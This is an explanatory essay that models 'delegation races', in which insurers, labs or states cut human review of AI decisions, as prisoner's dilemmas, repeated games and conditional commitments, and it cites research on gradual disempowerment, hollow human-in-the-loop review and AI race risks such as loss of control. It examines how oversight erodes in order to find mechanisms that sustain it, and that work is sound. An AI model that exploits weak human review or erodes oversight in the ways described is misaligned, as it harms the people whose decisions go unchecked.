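# Mechanisms that turn AI delegation races into stable cooperation

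## The delegation race as a game

In a delegation race, each rival hands more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), with less human review, because the others do so or might. The rivals can be companies, research laboratories or states. Each gains by cutting review while the others keep it, but all may end up worse off once everyone has cut it. A delegation race differs from a development race, in which rivals compete to build more powerful AI, because it can happen even when they all buy the same ordinary software from the same vendor.

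Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes such situations with a small table of payoffs. One can work out from the table why the rivals keep cutting review and how much would have to change before they stopped.

### What counts as human review

Human review means that a person examines an AI decision and has the time, information and authority to change it, so only clicking "approve" does not count. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable. AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, produce material faster than people can check it. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. People are also more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own.

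An organisation's oversight level is the share of its AI decisions that humans review, together with how thorough those reviews are. An organisation can review a large share of decisions with almost no thoroughness. For example, *Humanizing pulmonary care in the era of acoustic artificial intelligence* cites an allegation in a court filing that clinicians at the American health insurer Cigna signed off more than 300,000 refusals of payment in ten weeks, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

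Restraint means keeping human review even though dropping it would bring a private gain. An insurer that keeps its reviewers because they save it money is not showing restraint in this sense, and it needs no mechanism to keep them.

### Why a competitor drops review

American health insurers require prior authorization for many treatments, which means they decide in advance whether a patient's plan covers the care. Suppose two competing insurers use AI to assess these requests, and each must decide whether a medical professional has to check the AI's refusals before they go out. Checking takes time and adds salary costs. An insurer that stops checking can answer sooner and charge lower premiums, so some of the other's customers will switch to it. The other insurer must then either keep paying its reviewers out of a shrinking income or drop review as well. It may even drop review first if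 it suspects that its competitor is about to.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the general version of this argument as part of explaining how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any sudden takeover by AI. As AI gets better and faster at decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use, they expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control, perhaps until the careful companies cannot compete at all. Other pressures also favor delegating to AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people means following rules on wages, safety and social security that have few equivalents for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the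 human skills it requires, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

That last pressure matters a good deal for review. Mitchell and colleagues gather evidence that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to check it. A firm that drops review for a few years may struggle to restore it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that managers who keep review despite competitive pressure will lose their place to managers who drop it, so the market could end up with little review even if most managers would have preferred to keep it. They base this on reasoning about incentives, and the paper does not measure how large the competitive disadvantage of keeping review is.

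Insurance offers some evidence of how much companies gain by delegating, though none of it is decisive. According to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability*, the cost of handling claims at Lemonade, an American insurer known for automating them, fell from 13% of premiums to 7% in the three years to the third quarter of 2025. Many larger insurers spend about 9%, and a two-point advantage would help Lemonade undercut them. But the figures are the company's own, and they concern a business that sells car insurance among other things. They also cover all the costs of handling claims, so they do not show how much of the saving came from having fewer people check decisions. The evidence on speed is one person's account, repeated by an advocacy group. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* quotes a former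 Cigna medical director, who described pressure to rush through claims and superiors "more concerned about being fast than being right".

Some evidence seems to point the other way. Insurers have generally not announced that machines now refuse care on their own. When 16 American states surveyed 93 health insurers, 52 listed approving prior-authorization requests as a task for AI in their individual plans, and only 9 listed denying them, according to a summary by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). In a small survey from summer 2026, 72% of health plan executives said that clinical recommendations should always get human review, however capable the AI (Rosanes, *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it*).

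This probably doesn't mean that there is no race. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law already requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial. The insurers' behaviour is therefore partly the result of an existing mechanism, and is weak evidence of what they would do without it. The paper also describes a "toothless human-in-the-loop", reporting concerns that the reviews are not thorough enough and that insurers press reviewers to follow the AI's recommendations closely to cut costs. It warns that hard evidence on how insurers use these tools remains scarce. If the concerns are well founded, insurers now compete by reducing the time people spend on each denial rather than the share of denials people check.

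### The payoffs

The table below shows each insurer's payoffs, with a higher number being better for that insurer. The payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real insurers.

| | Insurer B keeps review | Insurer B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer A keeps review** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Insurer A drops review** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

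If both keep review, both pay for reviewers, but the reviewers catch wrongful refusals before these lead to appeals, lawsuits and angry customers. Each gets 4. If A alone drops review, it saves money and wins customers from B, so it gets 5. B still has to pay its reviewers, but with revenue from fewer customers, so it gets 0. If B alone drops review, the payoffs are swapped. If both drop review, neither gains a price advantage, because both have cut the same cost, and both face the consequences of the errors they no longer catch. Each gets 2.

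If B keeps review, A gets 4 by keeping it and 5 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 0 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A does better by dropping review whatever B does, so dropping it is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop review and each gets 2, although each would have got 4 if both had kept it.

That outcome is also an equilibrium, a set of choices where no rival can gain by changing only its own. An insurer that went back to review by itself would fall from 2 to 0. There is no other equilibrium in the game. If both keep review, either can move from 4 to 5 by dropping it, and if only one keeps it, that one can move from 0 to 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because dropping review is dominant, although all the rivals would rather everyone keep it than everyone drop it.

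An insurer that drops review gains 1 by undercutting a careful competitor, or 2 by not being the only careful one left. In this example, fear is a stronger motive than ambition, and an insurer with no wish to undercut its competitor would still drop review if it expected that competitor to do so.

The same pattern appears outside insurance. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, includes an invented case in which two dominant AI platforms must each choose between fully automating their clients' work and phasing automation in with guarantees for human staff. A platform does best if it alone automates fully and worst if it alone phases automation in. This case differs in that jobs are at stake as well as oversight.

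With more than two rivals, the temptation to drop review can grow. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why in a model of a different decision, whether to replace workers with AI. A firm saves money on each task it automates but also reduces demand across the whole market, and it bears only its share of that reduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automating a task saves 1 and reduces market demand by 3. With ten firms, a firm that automates a task gains 1 and loses 0.3, so it automates. If all ten do the same, each saves 1 and loses 3 for each task it automates. With only two firms, a firm would lose 1.5 by automating a task, so it would not automate. The result assumes that automation has no adjustment costs. Something similar should hold for human review wherever the damage from unchecked errors, such as public distrust of a whole industry, spreads across all the firms in it.

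The table counts only what the insurers gain and lose. It includes harm to patients only to the extent that the harm affects the insurers through appeals, court cases or lost business. If both insurers did better after both dropped review, while patients bore the damage, the insurers would have no dilemma, and any pressure for review would have to come from someone else.

The table also leaves out the delegation that benefits everyone. Insurers approve most prior-authorization requests, and Mello and colleagues consider the clear cases well suited to automation because patients wait less and medical reviewers have more time for difficult files. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, makes a similar distinction in *Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization*. It promises that insurers will answer at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, and that medical professionals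 will continue to review every request that an insurer does not approve for clinical reasons. When a request is plainly valid, dropping review leaves everyone better off, so there is no race to stop. The payoffs of 4, 2, 5 and 0 apply to decisions in which review catches errors that cost more than the checking.

### What a mechanism has to change

A promise to keep review does not change these payoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* makes the same point about firms that can all agree joint restraint would raise profits, even though each one's best action is still to automate. Talk helps when rivals only need to settle on one of several equilibria. A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, which is worse for all of them than joint restraint, so something has to change the payoffs.

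Suppose that dropping review now costs an insurer 1.5, whatever the other insurer does. For now, it does not matter whether this cost comes from a fine, a lawsuit, the loss of a valuable customer or something else.

| | Insurer B keeps review | Insurer B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer A keeps review** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3.5 |
| **Insurer A drops review** | A gets 3.5, B gets 0 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

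If its competitor keeps review, an insurer now does better by keeping it too (4 against 3.5), so joint restraint has become an equilibrium. If the competitor drops review, the insurer still does better by dropping it (0.5 against 0), so the bad equilibrium remains. This game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both keeping review is better for everyone than both dropping it, but keeping review is riskier because an insurer that does so alone gets 0. Which equilibrium the two insurers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

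Raising the penalty for dropping review to 2.5 makes keeping review the dominant strategy. If its rival keeps review, an insurer gets 2.5 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. If its rival drops review, the insurer gets −0.5 by dropping it too and 0 by keeping it. The thresholds are the two gains from dropping review in the original table. A mechanism makes joint restraint an equilibrium if it takes away more than 1 from an insurer that drops review while its rival keeps it. If it also takes away more than 2 from an insurer that drops review when its rival does too, restraint becomes dominant, and neither insurer has to guess what the other will do.

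Subsidizing an insurer that keeps review when its competitor drops it is not enough by itself to make both keep review. If a subsidy raises that insurer's payoff from 0 to 2.5 and the rest of the original table stays the same, an insurer whose competitor has dropped review will keep its own, since 2.5 beats 2. But an insurer whose competitor keeps review will still drop its own, since 5 beats 4. The likely result is that one insurer keeps review and the other drops it.

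### Four tests for a mechanism

Payoffs are easier to change in a model than for real insurers, laboratories or armies. Four questions apply to any proposal, and the insurers' pledge to keep medical review of refusals can illustrate each one.

1. Does restraint become a best reply? Given what its rivals do, a competitor must do at least as well by keeping review as by dropping it. The pledge achieves this only if breaking it costs an insurer more than the 1 that it would gain.

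2. Can others see a breach? AHIP calls medical review of refusals a standard already in place, while recent lawsuits, as KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reports, accuse insurers of refusing claims in a matter of seconds. A signature on each refusal cannot settle the matter, because it looks the same after twenty minutes of reading as after one second.

3. Does the threat or promise remain credible? A penalty affects the choice only if the competitors believe that somebody will impose it when the time comes. A regulator that threatened to close a large insurer over skipped reviews would also be threatening to leave its patients without cover, and the insurer might well doubt that it would go through with it.

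4. Is the cost below the loss avoided? In the example, joint restraint is worth 4 to each insurer and the race leaves each with 2, so a mechanism that costs each of them more than 2 is worse than the race it prevents. The reviewers' pay is already inside the 4. What has to stay under 2 is the expense of inspections, disputes and paperwork, along with the value of any harmless delegation that the mechanism blocks.

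## Repeated dealings between rivals

A rival can penalize a company for dropping review, even without a court or regulator. In the insurance example the two companies choose only once, but real insurers compete for mostly the same customers every year, and each can respond to what the other did the year before. An insurer that drops review while its competitor keeps it gains 1 in the first year. If the competitor then drops review too, each gets 2 a year from then on instead of 4.

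### When retaliation outweighs the gain

Suppose both insurers plan to keep review until one of them drops it, and then to go without it for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it deters a breach depends on how much the insurers care about later years. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff, and it includes the chance that the game continues. An insurer that values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's, but sees only a two-in-three chance of still being in this market then, has a δ of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

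If its competitor follows the strategy, an insurer that keeps review gets 4 every year, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. An insurer that drops review gets 5 in the first year and 2 in every later year, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping review is at least as good when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

The numerator of the fraction is what a competitor gains in the year it cheats, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other retaliates. When δ is 0.5, keeping review is worth 8 and dropping it is worth 7, so the threat of retaliation deters cheating. When δ is 0.2, keeping review is worth 5 and dropping it is worth 5.5, so the threat fails.

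Neither insurer has to promise to carry out this threat, because once one has dropped review for good, the other's best reply is to drop it too. But the threat fails if an insurer will keep review whatever happens, on principle or because its contracts require it. A competitor can then drop review and collect 5 every year.

### The folk theorem and its limit

The grim trigger is one case of a more general result, the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. If two players repeat a game forever and are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. With more than two players, the proof needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

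Each insurer in the example can always secure 2 by dropping review, so any arrangement that gives both more than 2 on average can be an equilibrium. Joint restraint qualifies because it gives each insurer 4. An unequal deal in which B always keeps review and A drops it one year in four also qualifies. A then averages 4.25 and B averages 3, which B accepts because the alternative is 2. Insurers could also use the same kind of threat to keep their premiums high.

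The theorem shows that restraint is possible, but not that it will happen. However patient the insurers are, it is still an equilibrium for both to drop review every year. If each expects the other to drop review no matter what, an insurer that keeps review loses 2 this year and gains nothing later. Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

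Suppose an insurer must choose between following the grim trigger and dropping review every year, and believes its competitor will do one or the other. We can then calculate how confident it must be that the competitor will follow the grim trigger before it does better by keeping review.

| Discount factor (δ) | Confidence needed that the competitor will start by keeping review |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
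| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 11% |

At a δ of 1/3, restraint is an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt about the competitor would undo it.

### What people do in repeated dilemmas

Laboratory experiments suggest that this doubt matters greatly. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. In the repeated versions, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Most subjects played several such games, usually with a new partner each time.

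By the seventh game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the opening round when the payoffs and the chance of continuing made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 14% when they did not. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but about half of the subjects still defected when they could have sustained cooperation, and the rates varied widely from one set of payoffs to another.

A better predictor was whether cooperation was risk dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the seventh game, 56% cooperated when cooperation was risk dominant and 16% when it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in a game played once. For the two insurers, cooperation becomes risk dominant at a δ of 0.6, which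 is probably a more realistic threshold than 1/3, though many people defect even above it.

Experience also affects cooperation. For a dilemma somewhat milder than the insurers', Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how opening-round cooperation changes when the chance of another round rises from about 10% to about 90%. It increases from 49% to only 62% in a subject's first game, but from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. People seem to learn the value of a long relationship by playing through several of them. Insurers that have competed in dozens of regional markets may have learned this, but two governments deciding for the first time whether to let AI act without review have not.

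The subjects did punish defection. Three strategies account for most of the behaviour in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which researchers estimated strategies: always defecting, the grim trigger, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But the subjects were individuals who saw every move their partner made. A company's board may see much less of what its competitor does, and AI agents may play differently from both individuals and boards.

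### A race that one breakthrough can end

The insurers' game continues in the same way after a breach, but some races end when one player gets far enough ahead to win outright. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, models such a race between states building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Because the states are racing to develop AI, not to delegate to it, the results apply to delegation only by analogy.

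In the one-shot version, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below 0.5. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control of the AI or its misuse to make weapons.

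With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | The rival keeps to the baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The country keeps to the baseline** | 7 | 5.8 − c |
| **The country accelerates** | 8.2 − c | 7 − c |

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains 1.2 in expected prize and loses c. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in the country's chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. When the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 1, a country gets 7.2 by accelerating alone and 7 if both hold back, but both accelerate and each gets 6. When c exceeds the gain, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has one equilibrium where both hold back and another where both accelerate.

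In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, a country gets 7 − c by accelerating and 5.8 − c by holding back, so it does better by accelerating however large c is. The rival has already exposed both countries to the danger, and holding back would not reduce it. Fear of a shared catastrophe can therefore make joint restraint possible, but in this model it can never rule out the race. A fine that falls only on the country that accelerates would work differently, because a country could avoid it by holding back even if its rival accelerated.

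This assumes that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, one of the assumptions that Abraham and colleagues say later work could change. With these numbers, if the second country's acceleration increased the shared harm by more than 1.2, each country would hold back even against a rival that accelerated.

In the repeated version, the countries choose a pace in every round. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs above, and the game ends. With probability p, it does not arrive, the game continues, and the countries earn payoffs from ordinary progress: C each if both keep to the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

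Suppose first that each country picks a pace at the start and cannot change it. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium if

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Abraham and colleagues count a high p, and so a long expected wait for AGI, among the conditions that favour cooperation. That is right if the baseline payoff during the wait, C, is higher than the payoff from accelerating alone, F. If F is larger than C, as with the insurers' payoffs of 5 and 4, a long wait works against cooperation, because the cheat gains the difference every round and nobody can respond.

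Retaliation changes that. Under the grim trigger, both countries accelerate for good after any breach. Rearranged slightly, the condition for cooperation is

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is a country's loss from a permanent race, which is the shared danger plus the better returns it would have earned from joint restraint until AGI arrived. The right side is its gain from cheating, which is a better chance of winning this round plus one round of extra returns if nobody wins.

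Setting C, D and F to zero isolates the effect of retaliation and reduces the condition to c > 1.2(1 − p). With c = 1, where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, the two countries can now sustain restraint as long as the chance of a breakthrough in any one round is below five in six. With c = 0.3, that chance must be below one in four. Restoring the other returns makes a long horizon more valuable, because each unit by which C exceeds D has a weight of 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9.

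An AI delegation race usually has no single prize like AGI. The nearest equivalent is a lead that leaves the other side unable to compete, as when an insurer drives its competitor out of a market or an army wins a war because its weapons did not wait for human approval. If one lapse in cooperation is likely to produce that kind of lead, the other side may never get the chance to retaliate.

### What weakens the threat

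The strategy can fail when both rivals know when their dealings will end. If two insurers know that a public contract expires in five years and that they won't meet again, neither can punish the other after the fifth year, so both drop review in that year. Knowing this, they have no reason to keep review in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often still cooperate in long games with a fixed end, and that a small doubt about the other player can explain it. If there is some chance that a competitor would punish a breach even when doing so hurts itself, a company may do better by cooperating until late in the game. The experiments fit this fairly well, since cooperation tends to collapse in the last rounds of games with a known end.

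A breach is also harder to deter when it brings a lasting advantage. Some customers who switch to a cheaper insurer will stay after the price difference disappears. Suppose these customers are worth an extra 1 a year to the cheat, so it gets 3 a year after retaliation instead of 2. The required δ then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If they are worth an extra 2 a year, the cheat gets 4 a year after retaliation, the same as under joint restraint, so no amount of patience will deter it.

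Being behind may push people to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps, compared with 1 step for a safe move. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players in the 90% group chose unsafe moves about as often as those in the 60% group. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one and, to some extent, if they were behind.

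The researchers had not planned these last comparisons, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The experiment was also about developing AI, not delegating to it. Still, it suggests a problem for the grim trigger. People do respond to a breach with one of their own, as the strategy requires, but they may also cut corners when they are losing, even if there has been no breach.

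More rivals make restraint more fragile, even if the payoffs stay the same. With a δ of 0.9, an insurer facing one competitor needs to be only 11% confident that the competitor will keep review. With nine competitors, any one of which could do the same damage by dropping review, it must be 11% confident that all nine will keep it. If they decide independently, that requires about 78% confidence in each, or 96% with a δ of 0.5. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2025), an experiment that varied the number of players, found that this kind of model predicts long-term cooperation well, though it has limitations for first encounters.

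Retaliation in a large group also harms rivals that didn't cheat. An insurer that drops review to punish one cheat takes customers from the eight others that did nothing wrong. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) emphasizes that cooperation in large groups depends on what members know about one another and which rewards and punishments they can use.

Even with two rivals, the punishment hurts the innocent one. After a breach, both get 2 a year instead of 4, so the cheat can propose that they resume cooperating, and the victim gains by agreeing. But if both expect this to happen, the threat of punishment won't deter cheating. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players would carry out punishments that harm them both.

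They also show that a prisoner's dilemma allows a punishment that avoids the problem. The cheater has to cooperate alone for a while, and then both return to normal. In the insurance example, the insurer that cheated would keep review for a year while its competitor dropped it. The competitor gets 5 that year, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The cheater gets 0, but refusing would restart the punishment, so it would gain 2 now and return to 4 a year later. It therefore accepts if 4δ is at least 2. Forgiveness thus raises the required discount factor δ from 1/3 to 1/2.

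A government would probably not agree to such a penance in military matters. Both kinds of punishment can also harm outsiders, because they consist of decisions that nobody reviews. When one insurer punishes another, patients receive the unchecked refusals. And if reviewers lose their skills when they stop checking, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, a long punishment may be difficult to reverse. This would make the grim trigger a more credible threat, since the rivals could not easily negotiate a return to joint review, but it would also make retaliating against an innocent competitor a very damaging mistake.

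### Whether faster decisions help

The "year" in these calculations is the time a rival takes to notice a breach and respond. AI could shorten this to days, because a company can retaliate by switching off a review step in its software much faster than it can hire and train reviewers.

Faster retaliation helps most with rivals that have short horizons. An insurer that weights each year's payoff at 0.9 of the previous year's would be deterred even if its competitor took ten years to respond, because 0.9 to the tenth power is still above 1/3. An insurer that uses a weight of 0.5 would be deterred only if it expected a response within about 19 months.

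But AI also speeds up what the cheat can do before rivals respond. Suppose it lets an insurer decide a hundred times as many cases a month, while competitors notice and respond only ten times as fast because people still have to study the evidence and agree on what to do. The insurer then makes ten times as many unreviewed decisions before retaliation begins. If the lasting advantage grows in proportion, an advantage once worth 0.2 a year is now worth 2, the point at which no threat of retaliation works. So faster AI supports restraint if responses speed up at least as much as decisions do, and undermines it otherwise.

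Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect of delay in a model of two firms developing AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can agree to keep pace with safety research, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. When each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At low risk, the agreement fails however short the delay is, because racing is more profitable. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is below a certain length. At high risk, it can survive any delay, because a firm that cheated would endanger its own profits too much.

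That last case is encouraging for delegation only where unreviewed decisions could ruin the company or state that makes them. An insurer's wrongful refusals mostly harm its patients, so its competitors have to be able to see when it cuts review and respond before its advantage becomes permanent.

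## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Retaliation begins only after a rival has cheated, when the rival's advantage may already be permanent. Competitors could instead bind themselves in advance to keeping human review, though whether that helps depends on how they word the promise.

### A promise with a condition

Suppose insurer A signs an enforceable contract to keep review whatever insurer B does. B can get 4 by keeping review or 5 by dropping it, so it drops review. A then gets 0, instead of the 2 it would have got without the contract. B no longer has to fear that A will undercut it, but it can still gain by undercutting A. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that no unconditional promise by one player leads to joint cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

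A does better with a conditional commitment, a binding promise to keep review if B is bound to do the same. If B refuses to sign, A is not bound, so both insurers drop review as before and each gets 2. If B signs, both must keep review and each gets 4.

| | Insurer B signs | Insurer B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer A signs** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| **Insurer A does not sign** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

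Legal fees aside, signing never leaves an insurer worse off. If only one insurer keeps review, it gets 0, but if only one signs, it still gets 2, so signing takes very little trust in the competitor. Both refusing to sign is still an equilibrium, because one signature alone changes nothing. But even if signing costs 0.1 in legal fees, it is worthwhile as long as the competitor has more than a 5% chance of signing too.

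The promise has to depend on whether B is bound, not on whether B has kept review so far. If it depended on B's record, A would be playing tit-for-tat again, watching what B did and then responding, and B could collect 5 until A noticed.

The table also assumes that nobody breaks a signed promise. If the penalty for a breach is between 1 and 2, the insurers face a stag hunt again even after both have signed, and each will honour the contract only if it expects the other to. A penalty above 2 would solve this. For example, each insurer could deposit 2.5 with a third party, which would keep the deposit of any insurer that dropped review. Somebody would still have to detect the breach, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree.

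### Programs that read each other

If A's promise depends on B's, and B's depends on A's, the promises may never take effect. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz offered a solution in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

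*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes the program that Tennenholtz proposed for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and defects otherwise. If both insurers submit it, both keep review and each gets 4. If B submits anything else, A's program drops review and B gets at most 2. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium even if the insurers meet only once. The programs also avoid an endless loop of predicting each other, because they only compare two texts.

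But this solution is fragile, because if the two programs differed by one comma, both insurers would drop review, even if the rules meant the same thing. Oesterheld suggests a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When both insurers use such a program, each program simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates outright. Every simulation above it then copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. If the probability is 1%, this takes about 100 simulations on average. An insurer that always dropped review against this program would get 5 in 1% of cases and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.03, so it would do much better by cooperating.

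An insurer's board has no source code to publish, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that it is practical even for AI agents to reveal their code or full strategies. Companies mostly have to rely on contracts, whose wording can cause problems that comparing the text of two programs does not.

### When each promise waits for the other

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, use the example of two people planning a vacation. If each promises to go if the other goes and to stay home otherwise, they can keep their promises either by both going or by both staying home. If one promises to do the same as the other, and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their promises.

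Two insurers that each promise "I will keep review if you keep it" have the first problem, because both could drop review indefinitely without breaking their word. Bastianello and Ismail resolve such cases by selecting the outcome that is best for everyone, which here is joint review. If no such outcome exists, they treat the promises as a failed negotiation, which in their basic model gives everyone the worst payoff in the game. Players could also agree beforehand to toss a coin.

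*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids the circle by using commitments that depend on the other player's commitment instead of its eventual action. It proves that in a two-player game, such commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. For the insurers, this means any feasible outcome that gives each at least 2. The folk theorem for repeated games allows almost the same range, but only if the players are patient and keep meeting, whereas binding commitments work even if they are impatient and meet only once.

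The new theorem also does not determine which of these outcomes the players will reach, so the insurers still have to bargain over the terms.

Zhu and colleagues propose a procedure that separates bargaining from commitment. Each player proposes what it will do, sees the others' proposals, and then accepts or rejects the whole plan. The plan is binding only if every player accepts it; otherwise, all remain free to act as they choose. They prove that joint cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma under these rules. A contract that takes effect only once every party has signed works similarly.

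### Pledges when nobody knows the risk

The insurers know that dropping review will hurt them both. In other races, nobody may know whether a precaution is worthwhile, and a ban on cutting corners could prevent risks that are worth taking. Han and several co-authors have studied this problem with models of races to develop AI. The models do not cover delegation, but a team's choice between a slow, careful step and a quick, careless one resembles the choice of whether to keep human review.

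*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes two teams that must complete about 100 steps to win a prize of 10,000. A safe team pays a small cost and completes one step per round, while an unsafe team avoids that cost and, in the main example, completes 1.5 steps. The first team to finish takes the prize, or they share it if they finish together. But a team that wins by being unsafe may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

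If the chance of disaster is 60%, two safe teams each earn an average of 50 per round in prize money, and two unsafe teams each earn 30. If only one team is unsafe, it earns 60 and the other earns nothing. These payoffs rank in the same order as the insurers' 4, 2, 5 and 0, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma depends on the level of risk. If r is the chance of disaster and s is the unsafe team's speed, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > s(1 − r), or equivalently r > 1 − 1/s. When s is 1.5, the risk must be above 33%. But teams in the model copy whoever earns more, and safety tends to spread only if it pays against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires r > 1 − 1/(3s), or a risk above 78% at the same speed.

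| Chance of disaster | Better for the two teams | What teams come to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Both safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Both safe | Safe |

Tit-for-tat does not help in this model. A careful team sees its rival's first unsafe step only after the rival is half a step ahead. If both then move at the same speed, the rival keeps its lead and wins the entire prize.

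Han and colleagues therefore let a safe team slow down an unsafe one, though doing so also slows the safe team. It might report the other team to the authorities or refuse to share its own work. Sanctions that slow the unsafe team a lot and the safe team only a little reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle range, where teams need the pressure, but also below 33%, where unsafe development leaves both teams better off. Rewards that speed up a safe rival do not have this side effect. In the middle range, however, they work better than punishment only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient even more. Teams also have little reason to give them, because a safe team does better by accepting rewards and giving none.

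A regulator that knew the risk could apply sanctions only above 33%. But when a technology is new, it probably won't know.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let the teams decide whether to expose themselves to sanctions. Before a race, two teams can pledge to be safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both accept it, and a team risks punishment only for breaking a pledge in force. The model has five strategies, which can be given these names:

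| Strategy | Accepts the pledge? | Behaviour in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing pledger | Yes | Safe if the other team also pledges, unsafe otherwise; punishes a partner that breaks the pledge |
| Passive pledger | Yes | Safe if the other team also pledges, unsafe otherwise; never punishes |
| False pledger | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe team | No | Always safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |

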